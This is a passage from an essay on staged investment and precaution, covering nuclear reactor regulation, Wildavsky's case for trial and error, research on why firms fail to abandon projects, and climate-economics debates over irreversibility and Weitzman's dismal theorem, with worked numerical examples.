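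Prevention also made the regulators' job much harder. While they trusted containment, they only had to estimate how bad an accident could be. To prevent accidents, they had to foresee every way one could start, and there was always another combination of failures to consider. Government studies estimated that building a plant took 3.5 hours of labor per kilowatt for plants due in the early 1970s, and 13 to 18 hours by the mid-1980s. Safety changes accounted for part of the increase, which helps explain why Pindyck found that changing regulation contributed so much to uncertainty about construction costs.

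The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed the weakness of prevention. After a maintenance mistake, a valve stuck open while the instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and turned off the emergency cooling. Part of the core seems to have melted, in a sequence that regulators had not foreseen. Yet the containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that the core released, and a presidential commission expected a negligible effect on public health. The accident also showed that a reactor could survive a remarkable number of errors, but one accident could not show that containment would hold in every meltdown, a guarantee that regulators had given up in 1967.

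### Why a laboratory could bound the loss

Biologists can learn a great deal from gene-splicing experiments on a few liters of bacteria in a sealed room. One escaped cell can multiply into billions, so the limit on possible harm depended both on this small scale and on evidence that the bacteria would die outside. Commercial reactors, by contrast, were more profitable when they were large, and a larger core put more strain on the building around it. Morone and Woodhouse point out that regulators could have guaranteed a similar limit for nuclear power by keeping reactors small or very remote.

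Pesticides cannot be contained this way, because farmers spray them over fields. Gene-spliced products that have to work outdoors cannot be contained either. In 1984 a federal judge delayed a field test of an engineered organism meant to protect crops from frost.

### Wildavsky's case for taking risks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people were too afraid of errors. He attacked "trial without error", the demand that innovators prove in advance that a technology will do no harm, in a 1979 letter of that title written just after the Three Mile Island accident, and at greater length in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody can prove this, so innovators could never begin. A vaccine that saves millions of people and kills a few would fail the test. Society would avoid new errors but learn less, and it would keep old dangers that the new technology might have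 reduced.

His historical example is the London gasworks explosion of 1865, which killed ten people and burned twenty. Newspapers warned that if all of London's gasholders exploded, the damage could reach half the towns in the country. No one could have promised beforehand that gas would never explode, but the industry flourished.

Wildavsky also drew on Morone and Woodhouse, who had been surprised by how well trial and error worked for pesticides. Beekeepers noticed dying bees in the 1870s, and entomologists confirmed that spraying was the cause by enclosing bees in a net with a tree and spraying the tree. Farmers then learned to spray after the blossom had gone. Later complaints and studies pushed manufacturers toward chemicals that break down faster. But some lessons came late. By the 1920s, arsenic in some orchard soils had reached more than forty times its natural level, and young trees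 struggled to grow. People could learn from these errors because the damage, though lasting, was limited in extent.

The political theorist Robert Goodin had argued that trial and error is suitable only if errors will be small and people can recognize and correct them at once. He thought nuclear power met neither condition. Wildavsky replied that engineers had improved reactors by running them, and that every new technology involves uncertainties that only experience can resolve. This shows that experience is valuable, but it does not answer Goodin's point that errors must be small. London's gas industry had an explosion it could survive and learn from, but another technology's largest accident may come before its small ones.

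Of the five conditions, Wildavsky paid most attention to what is lost by waiting and to the fact that some information comes only from acting, but he also considered catastrophe. In an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could bring down a whole system, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In the book he accepts that governments should regulate trials when large harm is probable and prevention is likely to help. He would also have limited nuclear power if it had threatened to dominate the energy supply, because, like Collingridge, he preferred variety.

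The requirement that prevention help is reasonable, since safety measures can backfire. An article in the magazine *Regulation* (1987) notes that restraints meant to stop a burst pipe from whipping can make a reactor's piping bind, and that repairing tiny flaws in a weld can weaken the metal.

Requiring that the harm be *probable* is harder to defend, because even a very unlikely disaster can be reason enough not to run a pilot. In the pilot example, staging was worth 40. If the pilot also had a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 10,000, the expected loss of 100 would reduce the plan's value to −60.

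The sociologist James Short raised other objections in a review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). He agreed that people must sometimes try the unknown in small doses. But he pointed out that scientists had discovered many hazards through research and careful monitoring, which governments had helped provide, so bold trials were not the only reason society had grown safer. He also objected that Wildavsky added up gains and losses across society and paid little attention to who bears them. People injured by an error may have had no part in deciding to run the trial.

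## 1993 to 2015: companies adopt staged commitment and find it hard to stop projects

When a company's experiment fails, the company and its investors usually bear most of the loss. Management scholars who took up option reasoning in the 1990s therefore had more justification than Wildavsky for assuming that a failed trial loses no more than the amount staked. They had more trouble with the condition that the decision-maker can and will stop the project.

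### From a pricing formula to a way of thinking

Managers had an argument for small steps before they had option theory. Around 1980, the management scholar James Brian Quinn described how large companies develop their strategies gradually, which he called logical incrementalism. Bowman and Hurry gave gradual investment an economic rationale in a 1993 article, which *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, 2004) summarizes. A firm's skills, patents and partnerships contain "shadow options", opportunities that nobody in the firm has noticed. When managers recognize one and put a little money into it, it becomes a real option. Exercising it may open another, and Bowman and Hurry called the resulting series an option chain.

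In their account, an investment has option value if it creates later choices and gives the firm better access to them than others have. Writers on strategy often forget the second condition. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) explains that if a firm could enter a market later on the same terms, it would have no reason to pay for an early position.

Rita McGrath, of Columbia Business School, applied the idea to research and development in 1997. Li, James, Madhavan and colleagues (2007) explain in *Real Options: Taking Stock and Looking Ahead* that she treated research spending as the price of the option and the cost of bringing the product to market as the exercise price. The option gives the firm a claim on the product's commercial value. In a 1999 article on failure, McGrath added that a failed venture can teach the rest of the firm something very valuable.

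According to *Real Options Analysis*, companies began using these methods in the mid-1990s, starting with oil and gas. Consultants and in-house analysts applied them to major investments, in some firms regularly. The drug company Merck used option analysis for its research. Bowman and Moskowitz re-examined the Merck case in 2001 and stressed how hard it is to find a pricing model whose assumptions fit a real project, and to estimate the model's inputs.

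Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, list six of these numbers. They consider four especially hard to specify for a strategic opportunity: what the project is worth, what it will cost to launch, how volatile its value is, and how long the firm can wait. Changing only the last two can roughly double the result. Suppose a project is worth 100 today and would cost 100 to launch. With interest ignored, the standard formula for share options gives a value of 22 for the right to launch it in two years at 40 percent volatility, and 45 for the right to launch it in four years at 60 percent volatility. No market price shows a research manager which assumptions are correct, and a manager who wants the project funded has a reason to prefer the larger figure.

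### Adner and Levinthal: a series of investments is not yet an option

Adner and Levinthal accepted the logic of option theory but objected to scholars and managers calling every gradual investment a real option. As in the pilot example, the flexibility comes from being able to abandon the project after bad news, so a firm that will pay every installment regardless gains no flexibility by investing in stages.

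Adner and Levinthal compared such a project with a share option. The option's holder cannot make the shares more valuable but can look up their price at any time, so he can buy the option and wait for news, which they called "wait and see". A company developing a new technology has to "act and see". As with Pindyck's technical uncertainty, its learning depends on doing the work, which also changes what the technology is worth. The company also discovers uses that nobody had in mind at the start.

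These discoveries make it hard to say when a project has failed. The philosopher Karl Popper held that no test can prove a hypothesis, since a later test may refute it. Adner and Levinthal thought companies have the opposite problem, because one success proves that a project can succeed but no number of failures proves that it can't. Customers in one market may want a product that customers in another rejected, and engineers who miss a technical target may reach it with more time.

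In principle, a firm can stop a project without proof that it will fail. Suppose each attempt at a problem costs 10 and success is worth 40. If the chance of success is 50 percent on the first attempt, 20 percent after one failure and 10 percent after two, the first attempt gains 10 on average, the second loses 2 and the third loses 6. The firm should give up after one failure, even though success is still possible. But these percentages are judgments, and the people who know enough to make them usually work on the project.

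Real options also seldom have an expiry date. A drug company that began a research project on Monday doesn't consciously decide on Tuesday whether to continue it. Without a deadline, people in the firm have to negotiate when the project ends, and Adner and Levinthal expected their influence to affect the outcome more than the project's merits. The lack of a deadline also weakens the assumption that losses are bounded. A firm may know that a project costs 10 million dollars a year, but if it doesn't know how many years the project will run, it doesn't know how much it could lose in total.

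Executives and project managers also want different things. Executives who oversee many projects can drop one without much consequence, so they are "holding the option". The manager of that project is "being the option". His career may depend on the project, and he knows less about what else the company could do with the money. His dedication makes the project more likely to succeed but also makes him a poor judge of when to end it. At one high-technology firm, managers told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally decided to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

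They proposed making projects rigid. Before work begins, the firm should specify which markets and technical approaches the team may try and set strict milestones and deadlines. If the team misses them, the firm should end the project. They doubted that a whole firm could bind itself this way, since it would have to ignore good opportunities that turned up later, but it can more easily bind a project team.

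A team that must stop when its original plan fails can't pursue something better that it found along the way, which is how many innovations begin. Adner and Levinthal therefore thought real options suited well-defined investments, such as an overseas factory or a license to use an invention, better than open-ended development of new technology. They suggested that for open-ended development, a firm may do better to plan a sequence of experiments on the most promising paths.

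They also proposed a test of whether a firm truly uses real options. Such a firm should abandon projects earlier than other firms do, and abandon a larger share of them. Investing a little at first and more later does not show that a firm uses real options, because firms that learn slowly or find rapid growth expensive do the same.

### The reply: changing course also counts

McGrath and her colleagues published their reply in the same issue of the *Academy of Management Review*. They accepted that people within a firm disagree about when to stop a project, and that unwarranted hope is dangerous. But they thought Adner and Levinthal had defined options far too narrowly. Scholars also used the term for a firm's growth opportunities as a whole, for particular choices such as delaying or expanding, and for a general approach to strategy. A firm can respond to bad news by shrinking a project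 or putting it to another use, as well as by ending it. On this view, the projects with flexible aims that Adner and Levinthal excluded contain many options.

They also objected that managers know least at the beginning, when they set the criteria. They imagined a company that sends a boat up an uncharted river to look for gold. The captain has to choose a way around an island and may meet a waterfall. He finds the gold closer to the coast than anyone had expected, so the company builds a railroad instead of using boats. A captain who had to turn back as soon as the original route proved wrong would not have found the gold.

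They also thought firms could end projects by means other than fixed criteria. A firm can change the managers in charge, have different people start and evaluate projects, or announce a spending limit publicly. They cited Montealegre and Keil's field study of the automated baggage system at Denver International Airport, where managers gave up the original plan in four steps: they recognized that there was a problem, re-examined what they had been doing, looked for alternatives and carried out an exit. Comparing the project's value with earlier expectations was only one part of this process.

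In spring 2001 McGrath advised a team at a large company that wanted to offer services using Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. The team had planned a large, irreversible investment in software and systems, assuming that millions of people would own suitable devices within three years. She persuaded them to start with small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do, and to test as many assumptions as possible at low cost. The company later closed the venture as a separate business and made it part of an existing unit. Having sunk less money, it could change direction more easily. However, a single case described by the adviser is weak evidence for the method.

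In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal replied that abandonment involves a real tradeoff, and that their critics had treated it as a problem of carrying out the theory well. They argued that if a firm's experiments keep turning up new possibilities, it can't both stop projects efficiently and remain free to follow everything it finds.

Adner and Levinthal have the better argument on this point. If redirecting a project counts as using an option, a team can redirect it forever and still satisfy the theory, and it's hard to say what behavior would show that a firm was *not* using options. McGrath and her colleagues are right that a firm may gain by changing course, but each change needs its own spending limit. Otherwise the firm can lose more than its original stake.

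In their reply, McGrath and her colleagues also warned that although the loss on one financial option is bounded, investors who combine many positions may create connections they don't see. Their example was Long-Term Capital, a hedge fund that suffered massive losses even though it employed some of the people who had developed option theory. A cap on the loss from each project is not enough if one failure can bring down others. McGrath and her colleagues advised firms to keep projects separate so that their risks are not correlated.

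### Firms start projects as the theory predicts, but don't stop them

Firms seem to begin investments roughly as option theory predicts. Guiso and Parigi, cited by Li and colleagues, found that a rise in uncertainty from its average to the 95th percentile reduced Italian manufacturers' planned investment by 15.3 percent, with demand held constant. Kogut found in 1991 that companies were more likely to buy out a joint venture when its market grew unexpectedly, as the theory predicts if they regard the venture as an option to expand.

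McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, treated drug patents as options to develop a product. Across a large sample, firms were more likely to take out a new patent when the opportunity was broader, measured by how many claims a patent made and how many technological fields it covered.

None of this shows that firms stop after bad news, so Chi (2012), in *Venture Capitalists' Decision to Withdraw*, set out to test the theory on withdrawals. Venture capital suits this test because venture capitalists fund young companies in rounds and can refuse to join the next one. They are also experienced, face competition and profit from getting the decision right.

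*Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) examines how American venture capital firms decided whether to end investments, using data from 1989 to 2004. The more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end the investment, even though expected returns fell from round to round. If firms ended fewer investments in later rounds only because they had already dropped the weak companies, expected returns should not have kept falling.

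Guler's explanation is largely political. Partners within a firm have to protect their standing with each other, and they face pressure from co-investors and from the limited partners who supply the fund's money. She suggests that safeguards meant to correct one person's bias may expose the decision to these pressures. McGrath, who had urged companies to shut down failing projects ruthlessly, called the study sobering. She thought that if professional investors find it this hard to stop, ordinary companies may be far worse at it.

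The mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson tried to prevent this problem with a stage-gate process, in which a project must pass a review, or gate, before it receives money for its next stage. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, examined why projects got through anyway. At the early gates, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly refute a project's business case. Later they could have obtained the information to refute it, but by then people were focused on finishing the product and were less inclined to update the case. If somebody did revise it downward, the project attracted more attention from the organization, which seems to have made cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same patterns in data from a second company.

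The information arrived too late to be useful at the early gates, and by the time it arrived, the firm was no longer looking for it. So a company can divide its spending into stages as the theory recommends and still meet neither the first condition nor the fourth.

Some persistence is sensible. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes a process of "rational escalation", which depends on sunk costs. Suppose a firm has spent 70 of the 100 it needs to develop a product and then learns that sales will bring in only 40. It should spend the last 30, because finishing gains 10, even though the whole product loses 60. The same reasoning counted against abandoning the almost completed Zimmer nuclear plant. Reviewers may therefore be right to approve nearly every project they review late, so a firm that wants reviews to stop projects has to hold them before it has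 spent most of the money.

### What makes stopping easier

Experiments support Adner and Levinthal's belief in fixed criteria, but mainly when the decision-makers don't set the criteria themselves. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, from 1997, reports controlled experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. Most were strongly biased toward keeping it. Giving them better information or having them choose their own stopping rule at the launch helped little. Committing them at the launch to a rule set for them worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but neither method removed the bias completely.

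Two later experiments by Lee and colleagues, with 208 participants, are consistent with this. Participants persisted most with failing projects when they had set the goal themselves, less when somebody had assigned it, and least when they had inherited it (cited in Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026, *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*).

In two experiments with 302 innovation managers, Nickel and her colleagues compared people who had continued a project that failed with people who had dropped one that later proved promising. Having wrongly dropped a project led managers to expect more regret if they dropped the next one, which made those who focus strongly on possible gains more likely to continue with a failing project. Having wrongly continued had the opposite effect, but only among managers who worry less about avoiding losses. A company that has ended a project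 may therefore find it harder to end the next one if a competitor succeeds with something similar.

*Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) compared firms that drop products during development with firms that do not. Those that do tend to run more projects, allocate money in steps, employ managers to oversee the whole portfolio and reward people for ending projects efficiently. Running more projects probably helps a firm stop one because everyone can see where else the money could go, an advantage that a firm with a single large project lacks.

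It is harder to establish whether staged commitment improves performance. *Pulling the Plug* (Guler, 2018) found that venture capital firms differ in how likely they are to end investments, and that those better at ending them perform better. How the firms managed their successful investments did not explain the differences in performance. This fits Adner and Levinthal's argument, but firms that are good at stopping may also have other strengths that improve their performance.

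*Real Options Logic Revisited* (Klingebiel and Adner, 2015) separated three parts of staged commitment in a study of product innovation: releasing money in steps, starting with a small amount, and moving money from weak projects to strong ones. Firms that released money in steps had higher sales of new products. Neither starting small nor moving money showed a direct effect on its own, but the two together were associated with better results. A small first stake seems to be of little use unless the firm then acts on what it learns. The benefit from releasing money in steps fits Adner and Levinthal's argument less well, because firms can do this without following option logic in full.

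In *Resource Allocation Strategy for Innovation Portfolio Management*, Klingebiel and Rammer found a similar pattern across portfolios. Firms gained more from spreading money over many projects when they were selective at later stages, and those attempting more novel products gained the most. Without that selection, the cost of running many projects keeps growing.

Reuer and Leiblein's 2000 study of companies' international operations and joint ventures produced the least favorable result. In theory, both limit losses, since a company with plants in several countries can shift production when costs rise in one of them, and a parent can leave a joint venture because it is a separate organization. McGrath and her colleagues report that Reuer and Leiblein found that operating internationally did not limit losses in this way, and concluded that these investments were less flexible than people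 had supposed. Adner and Levinthal stress that joint ventures should be among the easiest investments to monitor and abandon, which makes mixed results there more telling.

There is also evidence that stopping projects has the drawback they described. McGrath (2009), in *Gems from the Ashes*, reports a study with Thomas Keil and Taina Tukiainen of every internal venture at a large European electronics manufacturer. A venture's main contribution was often the valuable capabilities it passed on to other ventures or to the company's existing businesses. A company that judged ventures only by their growth and profits would miss this. This doesn't show that the manufacturer should have kept the ventures running, since it could end a venture and keep the people and what they had learned.

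In all these cases, the researchers counted only the losses to the firms and their investors. A venture capital firm that funds a company for one round too many wastes money, but it can learn from the mistake, and other firms can take its place.

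## 1980 to 2015: climate economics, two kinds of irreversibility and losses without a bound

Climate economists asked what option reasoning recommends when everyone bears a loss and nobody can undo it. They found exceptions to the land economists' rule that the prospect of learning favors caution. They also found that the calculation can fail when nobody knows how large the loss could be.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extended the simple rule from land to pollution. Clearing wild land is the irreversible step, but with pollution the irreversible step can be a failure to act. Sewage feeds algae in a lake, and the algae sink and recycle the nutrients even after a town starts treating its sewage. The trout may never come back, because a less desirable fish may have taken their place. A government that controls the pollution can let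 it resume if it learns that the lake was safe, but one that waits may learn of the danger too late to undo the damage. If information will arrive either way, controlling the pollution has a quasi-option value, just as leaving land wild does.

But building a sewage plant is irreversible too, in the same sense as building a steel plant. If the lake turns out to have been safe without it, the town can't get its money back.

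### When prevention is also a sunk cost

Climate policy has this problem on a much larger scale. Carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere very slowly, so some of the harm from emissions is lasting. Insulating homes and building more efficient cars costs money that nobody can recover. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, notes that these two kinds of irreversibility have opposite implications, because lasting harm is a reason to act early and sunk investment is a reason to wait.

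Suppose unchecked emissions will cause harm of either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and a government has two periods in which to act. In one version, prevention costs 30 per period and the government can stop paying at any time, but the harm is permanent unless it pays in both periods. If it will learn nothing, it should not pay 60 to avoid an average harm of 50. Expecting to learn the truth before the second period should make it more cautious, because it can pay 30 now and another 30 only if the danger is real, which costs 45 on average.

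In another version, prevention is a single investment that costs 40 now or 60 later, and investing later still avoids all the harm. If the government expects no new information, it should invest now. If it will learn the truth, it should wait and invest only if the danger is real, which costs 30 on average. Here, expecting to learn makes the government *less* cautious today.

| Type of prevention | Best plan without learning | Best plan with learning |
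|---|---|---|
| Running expense, harm permanent after a delay | Do nothing (50) | Pay now, then decide (45) |
| Sunk investment, harm still avoidable after a delay | Invest now (40) | Wait, then decide (30) |

Real climate policy mixes the two. If delay makes part of the 100 unavoidable, waiting in the second version costs 30 plus half of that part. The government should then wait only if delay makes less than 20 unavoidable.

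But sunk investment is not always a reason to wait. A utility that builds a coal plant while scientists study the climate also sinks money, and it may have to close the plant early if their findings are bad. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes a 1995 passage in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes this point. Cutting emissions quickly may force companies to scrap existing equipment unnecessarily, but delay may force them to scrap equipment they build in the meantime before it wears out.

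Gollier and colleagues also describe two earlier models in which the simple rule failed. In Charles Kolstad's model (1996), a society that invests in pollution control can't quickly reduce its stock of control equipment if it then learns that the damage is small, so precautionary policies were a mistake. Alistair and David Ulph (1997) found that even in a textbook model of global warming, irreversibility sometimes justified larger emissions today.

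### Epstein's test and the role of risk aversion

In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general test for whether the prospect of learning more favors acting early or waiting. It compares how much worse off a society will be later for not having acted today if its beliefs stay the same with how much worse off it will be, on average, if it learns more. The prospect of learning favors early action if learning raises this penalty and waiting if learning lowers it.

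In the running-expense version without learning, a government that did not pay in the first period expects to lose 50. A government that did pay would spend another 30 to avoid the harm, so the penalty for not having acted is 20. With learning, the penalty is 0 if the danger is false and 70 if it is real, an average of 35. This is more than the first-period cost of 30, so the government should act. In the sunk-investment version, learning lowers the penalty from 50 to 30, which is less than the 40 cost of investing now.

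The test is hard to apply when pollution builds up over time, because the penalty can then move either way. Gollier and colleagues used a simple model of such pollution to find what determines the direction. They compared two societies that face the same risk from consuming a good that may prove toxic, but scientists in one will learn more about the risk than scientists in the other.

Their answer depends on attitudes to risk. Economists describe these with a utility function, in which each extra unit of consumption adds less well-being than the last. The well-being added by one more unit is called marginal utility. An index of relative risk aversion measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. At an index of 1, halving consumption hurts as much as doubling it helps. At 2, halving it hurts twice as much as doubling it helps.

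Expecting to learn has two opposite effects in the model. Better information will let the society choose its later consumption more wisely, so it expects to be better off and consumes more now. But it will also respond more strongly to what it learns, which makes its future more variable. A prudent society, one that saves more when its future becomes riskier, therefore consumes less now. The second effect is larger only if prudence, on the usual measure, is more than twice risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is the same at every level of consumption, it must be below 1 for this to hold.

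In a numerical example with an index of 0.5, better information cut the society's present consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if the society could not remove the pollutant later. At an index of 2, better information raised consumption when the society could remove the pollutant. When it could not, the two effects opposed each other, and better information sometimes lowered consumption and sometimes raised it. At an index of exactly 1, information made no difference unless irreversibility mattered. Gollier and colleagues suggest this might explain why learning hardly affected policy in several well-known climate models, which used an index of 1.

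Estimates of the index range from 0.1 to 100, but Pindyck puts 2 and 3 well within the consensus range. At those values, expecting to learn can easily weaken the case for acting now. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to stay more flexible when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis". A society that strongly dislikes risk may still want deep emissions cuts whatever it expects to learn. The result concerns only how much to adjust those cuts because it expects to learn more.

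People may also learn of a danger too late to avoid it. Martin Weitzman, who had earlier studied synthetic fuel plants with Newey and Rabin, discusses this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The climate takes centuries to respond fully to the gases already in the air, so people could be committed to severe warming long before they observe it, even though a catastrophe that develops slowly seems to leave time to learn and change course. In that case, the first of the five conditions fails even though people keep learning.

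### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The examples so far assume that the worst possible harm is 100. Weitzman asked what happens when nobody can put a limit on it.

Even if losses have no upper limit, the average loss can be finite if the chances fall fast enough as the losses grow. Suppose a loss of 10 has a chance of 1 in 10, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 100 times less likely. The loss of 10 then adds 1 to the average, the loss of 100 adds 0.1, the loss of 1,000 adds 0.01, and the total stays below 1.12. If each tenfold increase makes the loss only 10 times less likely, every size of loss adds 1 and the total grows without limit.

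Statisticians call the extreme end of a probability distribution its tail. As Weitzman uses the terms, a tail is thin if the chances fall at least exponentially as outcomes get more extreme, and fat if they fall more slowly. The bell curve has thin tails. But using it requires knowing how spread out the outcomes are, which people must estimate from a limited number of observations. The true spread might be much larger than the estimate. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a distribution that looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin, because extreme events rarely appear in the data.

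Weitzman combined this with a standard utility function, in which marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In his model, marginal utility grows exponentially with the size of the disaster, while the chance of a disaster that size falls much more slowly. The expected value of one more unit of consumption in the future is then infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. It holds only if the spread is uncertain and has no known upper limit, consumption can fall to zero, and marginal utility has no ceiling.

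Taken literally, the theorem implies that a society should give up almost all its income to reduce warming slightly. And if a small cut in emissions and a large one both have infinite expected benefits, comparing those benefits can't show which cut is better. Weitzman adds that some proposed remedies, such as nuclear power, altering the climate deliberately or storing carbon in the ocean floor, may have fat tails of their own.

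To estimate the danger, he averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He then allowed for gases that warming might release, for instance from thawing permafrost. This gave roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain" and thought this uncertainty was part of the problem.

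Weitzman did not think the infinity itself was important, and he removed it by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization ends. He based this minimum on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of that happening, much as economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people pay for safety. If avoiding the end of civilization is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, and the chance of civilization ending is 0.5 percent, a society with an index of 2 should give up 83 percent of its consumption to remove the danger. That share falls to 33 percent if avoiding the end is worth only 100 times a year's consumption, and rises to 98 percent if it is worth 10,000 times. The answer is now finite, but it depends almost entirely on the value of avoiding the end of civilization, which nobody knows how to measure.

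In his view, the only legitimate escape is to know, on strong independent grounds, that the total damage is limited, for example because the danger affects only one small part of what a society owns. This is the third of the five conditions, that each stage's loss is bounded, and an analyst can't meet it by simply assuming a limit.

### Replies from Pindyck and Nordhaus

Pindyck objected to the assumption that marginal utility has no upper limit. Someone close to starvation would value another unit of consumption very highly, but not infinitely. If marginal utility has any upper limit, the expected gain from reducing warming is finite even if the tail is fat.

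He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045 percent with the thin tail and 1.7 percent with the fat one. In his model, warming of 10°C destroys 91 percent of consumption. The table shows the expected value of one more unit of consumption, calculated from his model with an index of 2, for different temperatures at which marginal utility stops rising. Without warming, the value would be 1.

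| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No ceiling | 13.0 | Infinite |

With warming capped at 8°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions, because it makes moderately bad warming more likely. Pindyck is right that a fat tail alone does not determine how strong that case is. But the fat-tailed column also supports Weitzman, since its value nearly doubles when the cap rises from 8°C to 20°C, and nobody has experience of warming at either level.

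William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, also thought the theorem's assumptions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines a tiny chance that an asteroid will destroy the world unless people spend $10 trillion to deflect it. Under Weitzman's original utility function, they should pay however small the chance is, but Nordhaus thought no society would. He also showed that infinite expected losses require either a very fat tail or very high risk aversion.

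He uses earthquakes to show what this would mean for planners. Suppose a building code plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and keeps houses 100 meters from a fault. Planning for rarer earthquakes as well would usually change this distance only a little, and it would soon level off. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep rising to 200 meters, 400, 1,000 and beyond, so there would be no best distance.

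Nordhaus doubted that climate change is like this, and challenged Weitzman's estimates of warming. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, which gives an imprecise study as much influence as a precise one. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice data to put an upper bound of about 11°C on the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already replied to this kind of argument that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage such high temperatures would do.

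Nordhaus therefore looked at damage too, using economic declines in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1 percent of cases, but larger declines became rare so quickly that expected losses would be infinite only if the index of risk aversion were at least about 4. This is weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because a country ruined by war can trade with other countries and receive aid from them, while the world as a whole can't. The records also cover only disasters that people survived, so they can't show the probability of one that would leave no survivors.

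Nordhaus's most useful point is that the dismal theorem leaves out policy. The total expected loss may be infinite, but a decision-maker needs to know how much each option changes the loss. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do shouldn't affect how much we spend on asteroid defense. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case where the theorem applies, though he thought the possibility deserved constant attention. Weitzman wrote in 2011 that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them.

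A society may also face several possible catastrophes at once. Weitzman's list includes pandemics, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", although he thought climate change the most worrying. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in a 2015 paper that it can be wrong to avert every catastrophe, even when averting each one alone would be worth the cost. Each policy uses up a share of consumption, so giving up a further share reduces welfare more. Suppose there are ten independent dangers, and a society with an index of 2 would give up 20 percent of its consumption to remove any one of them, while removing each one costs 10 percent. In a model like theirs, the society should remove five. Removing a sixth would gain it nothing, and removing a seventh would leave it worse off.

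### A pilot that might cause ruin

The pilot example shows what a possible catastrophe does to staged commitment. The firm pays 10 to learn whether a project costing 100 will return 200 or nothing, and the plan is worth 40. Now suppose that the pilot itself has a chance q of causing ruin, which costs L. If that happens, the firm loses L and also the 50 that it would have gained, on average, from being able to invest after the pilot. The plan is then worth

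40 − q(50 + L).

The firm should run the pilot only if q is less than 40/(50 + L).

| Cost of ruin | Largest acceptable chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% |
| No limit | None |

If two people's estimates of the loss from ruin differ by a factor of a thousand, the risks they find acceptable will differ by about as much, even if they agree about everything else in the plan, including the value of what they would learn from the pilot.

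Experience is also a poor way to show that such a low risk is acceptable. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the chance of disaster is below 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000, the firm would need about 75,000 similar pilots without a disaster. Before the first pilot, it has to rely on other evidence, such as the tests that biologists ran on weakened bacteria before they relaxed their rules.

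If ruin costs 1,000,000, a study or safety measure that lowers the chance of ruin by 1 in 10,000 is worth 100, more than twice the value of the original plan. The firm should pay for it before the pilot, even if doing so delays the project considerably.

### Twenty stages in a row

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It can also be defined per stage, and a risk that is small at each stage can become large over many. If each stage has a 1 percent chance of causing ruin, the chance of getting through twenty stages is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 percent, and the chance of getting through a hundred is about 37 percent.

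A firm that splits a payment of 100 into twenty payments of 5 can stop after losing only 5, but the chance of ruin may not depend on the size of the payment. If only the finished system is dangerous, and the last stage has an 18 percent chance of ruin, that chance is still 18 percent however many small steps come before it.

Stages reduce this danger only if an earlier stage reveals it and the firm then stops. If earlier stages would give a clear warning in half of the cases where the last stage would be fatal, the risk falls from 18 percent to 9 percent. If the firm ignores half of those warnings, the risk falls only to 13.5 percent. Evidence on how companies treat failing projects suggests that 13.5 percent is at least as realistic as 9 percent.

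Experience might also make later stages safer. If each stage teaches the firm enough to halve the risk of the next, starting from 1 percent, its chance of surviving all twenty rises from 82 to 98 percent. That chance also depends on whether the stages share the same danger. If there is a 1 percent chance that the process is fatal every time, and otherwise it is harmless, a firm that survives the first stage will survive them all, so its overall chance is 99 percent. If each stage brings a new danger, surviving the earlier ones is little evidence that the next is safe. People who cite a run of safe stages as evidence that the next will be safe therefore need to show that it resembles them.

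### Waiting can be dangerous too

We have assumed so far that a firm loses nothing by not running the pilot, but waiting also causes losses, and some of them may be as permanent as the harm it is meant to avoid. For example, a town that delays treating its sewage may permanently damage its lake. Weitzman asked whether his precautionary reasoning, "if taken too literally", would freeze all progress.

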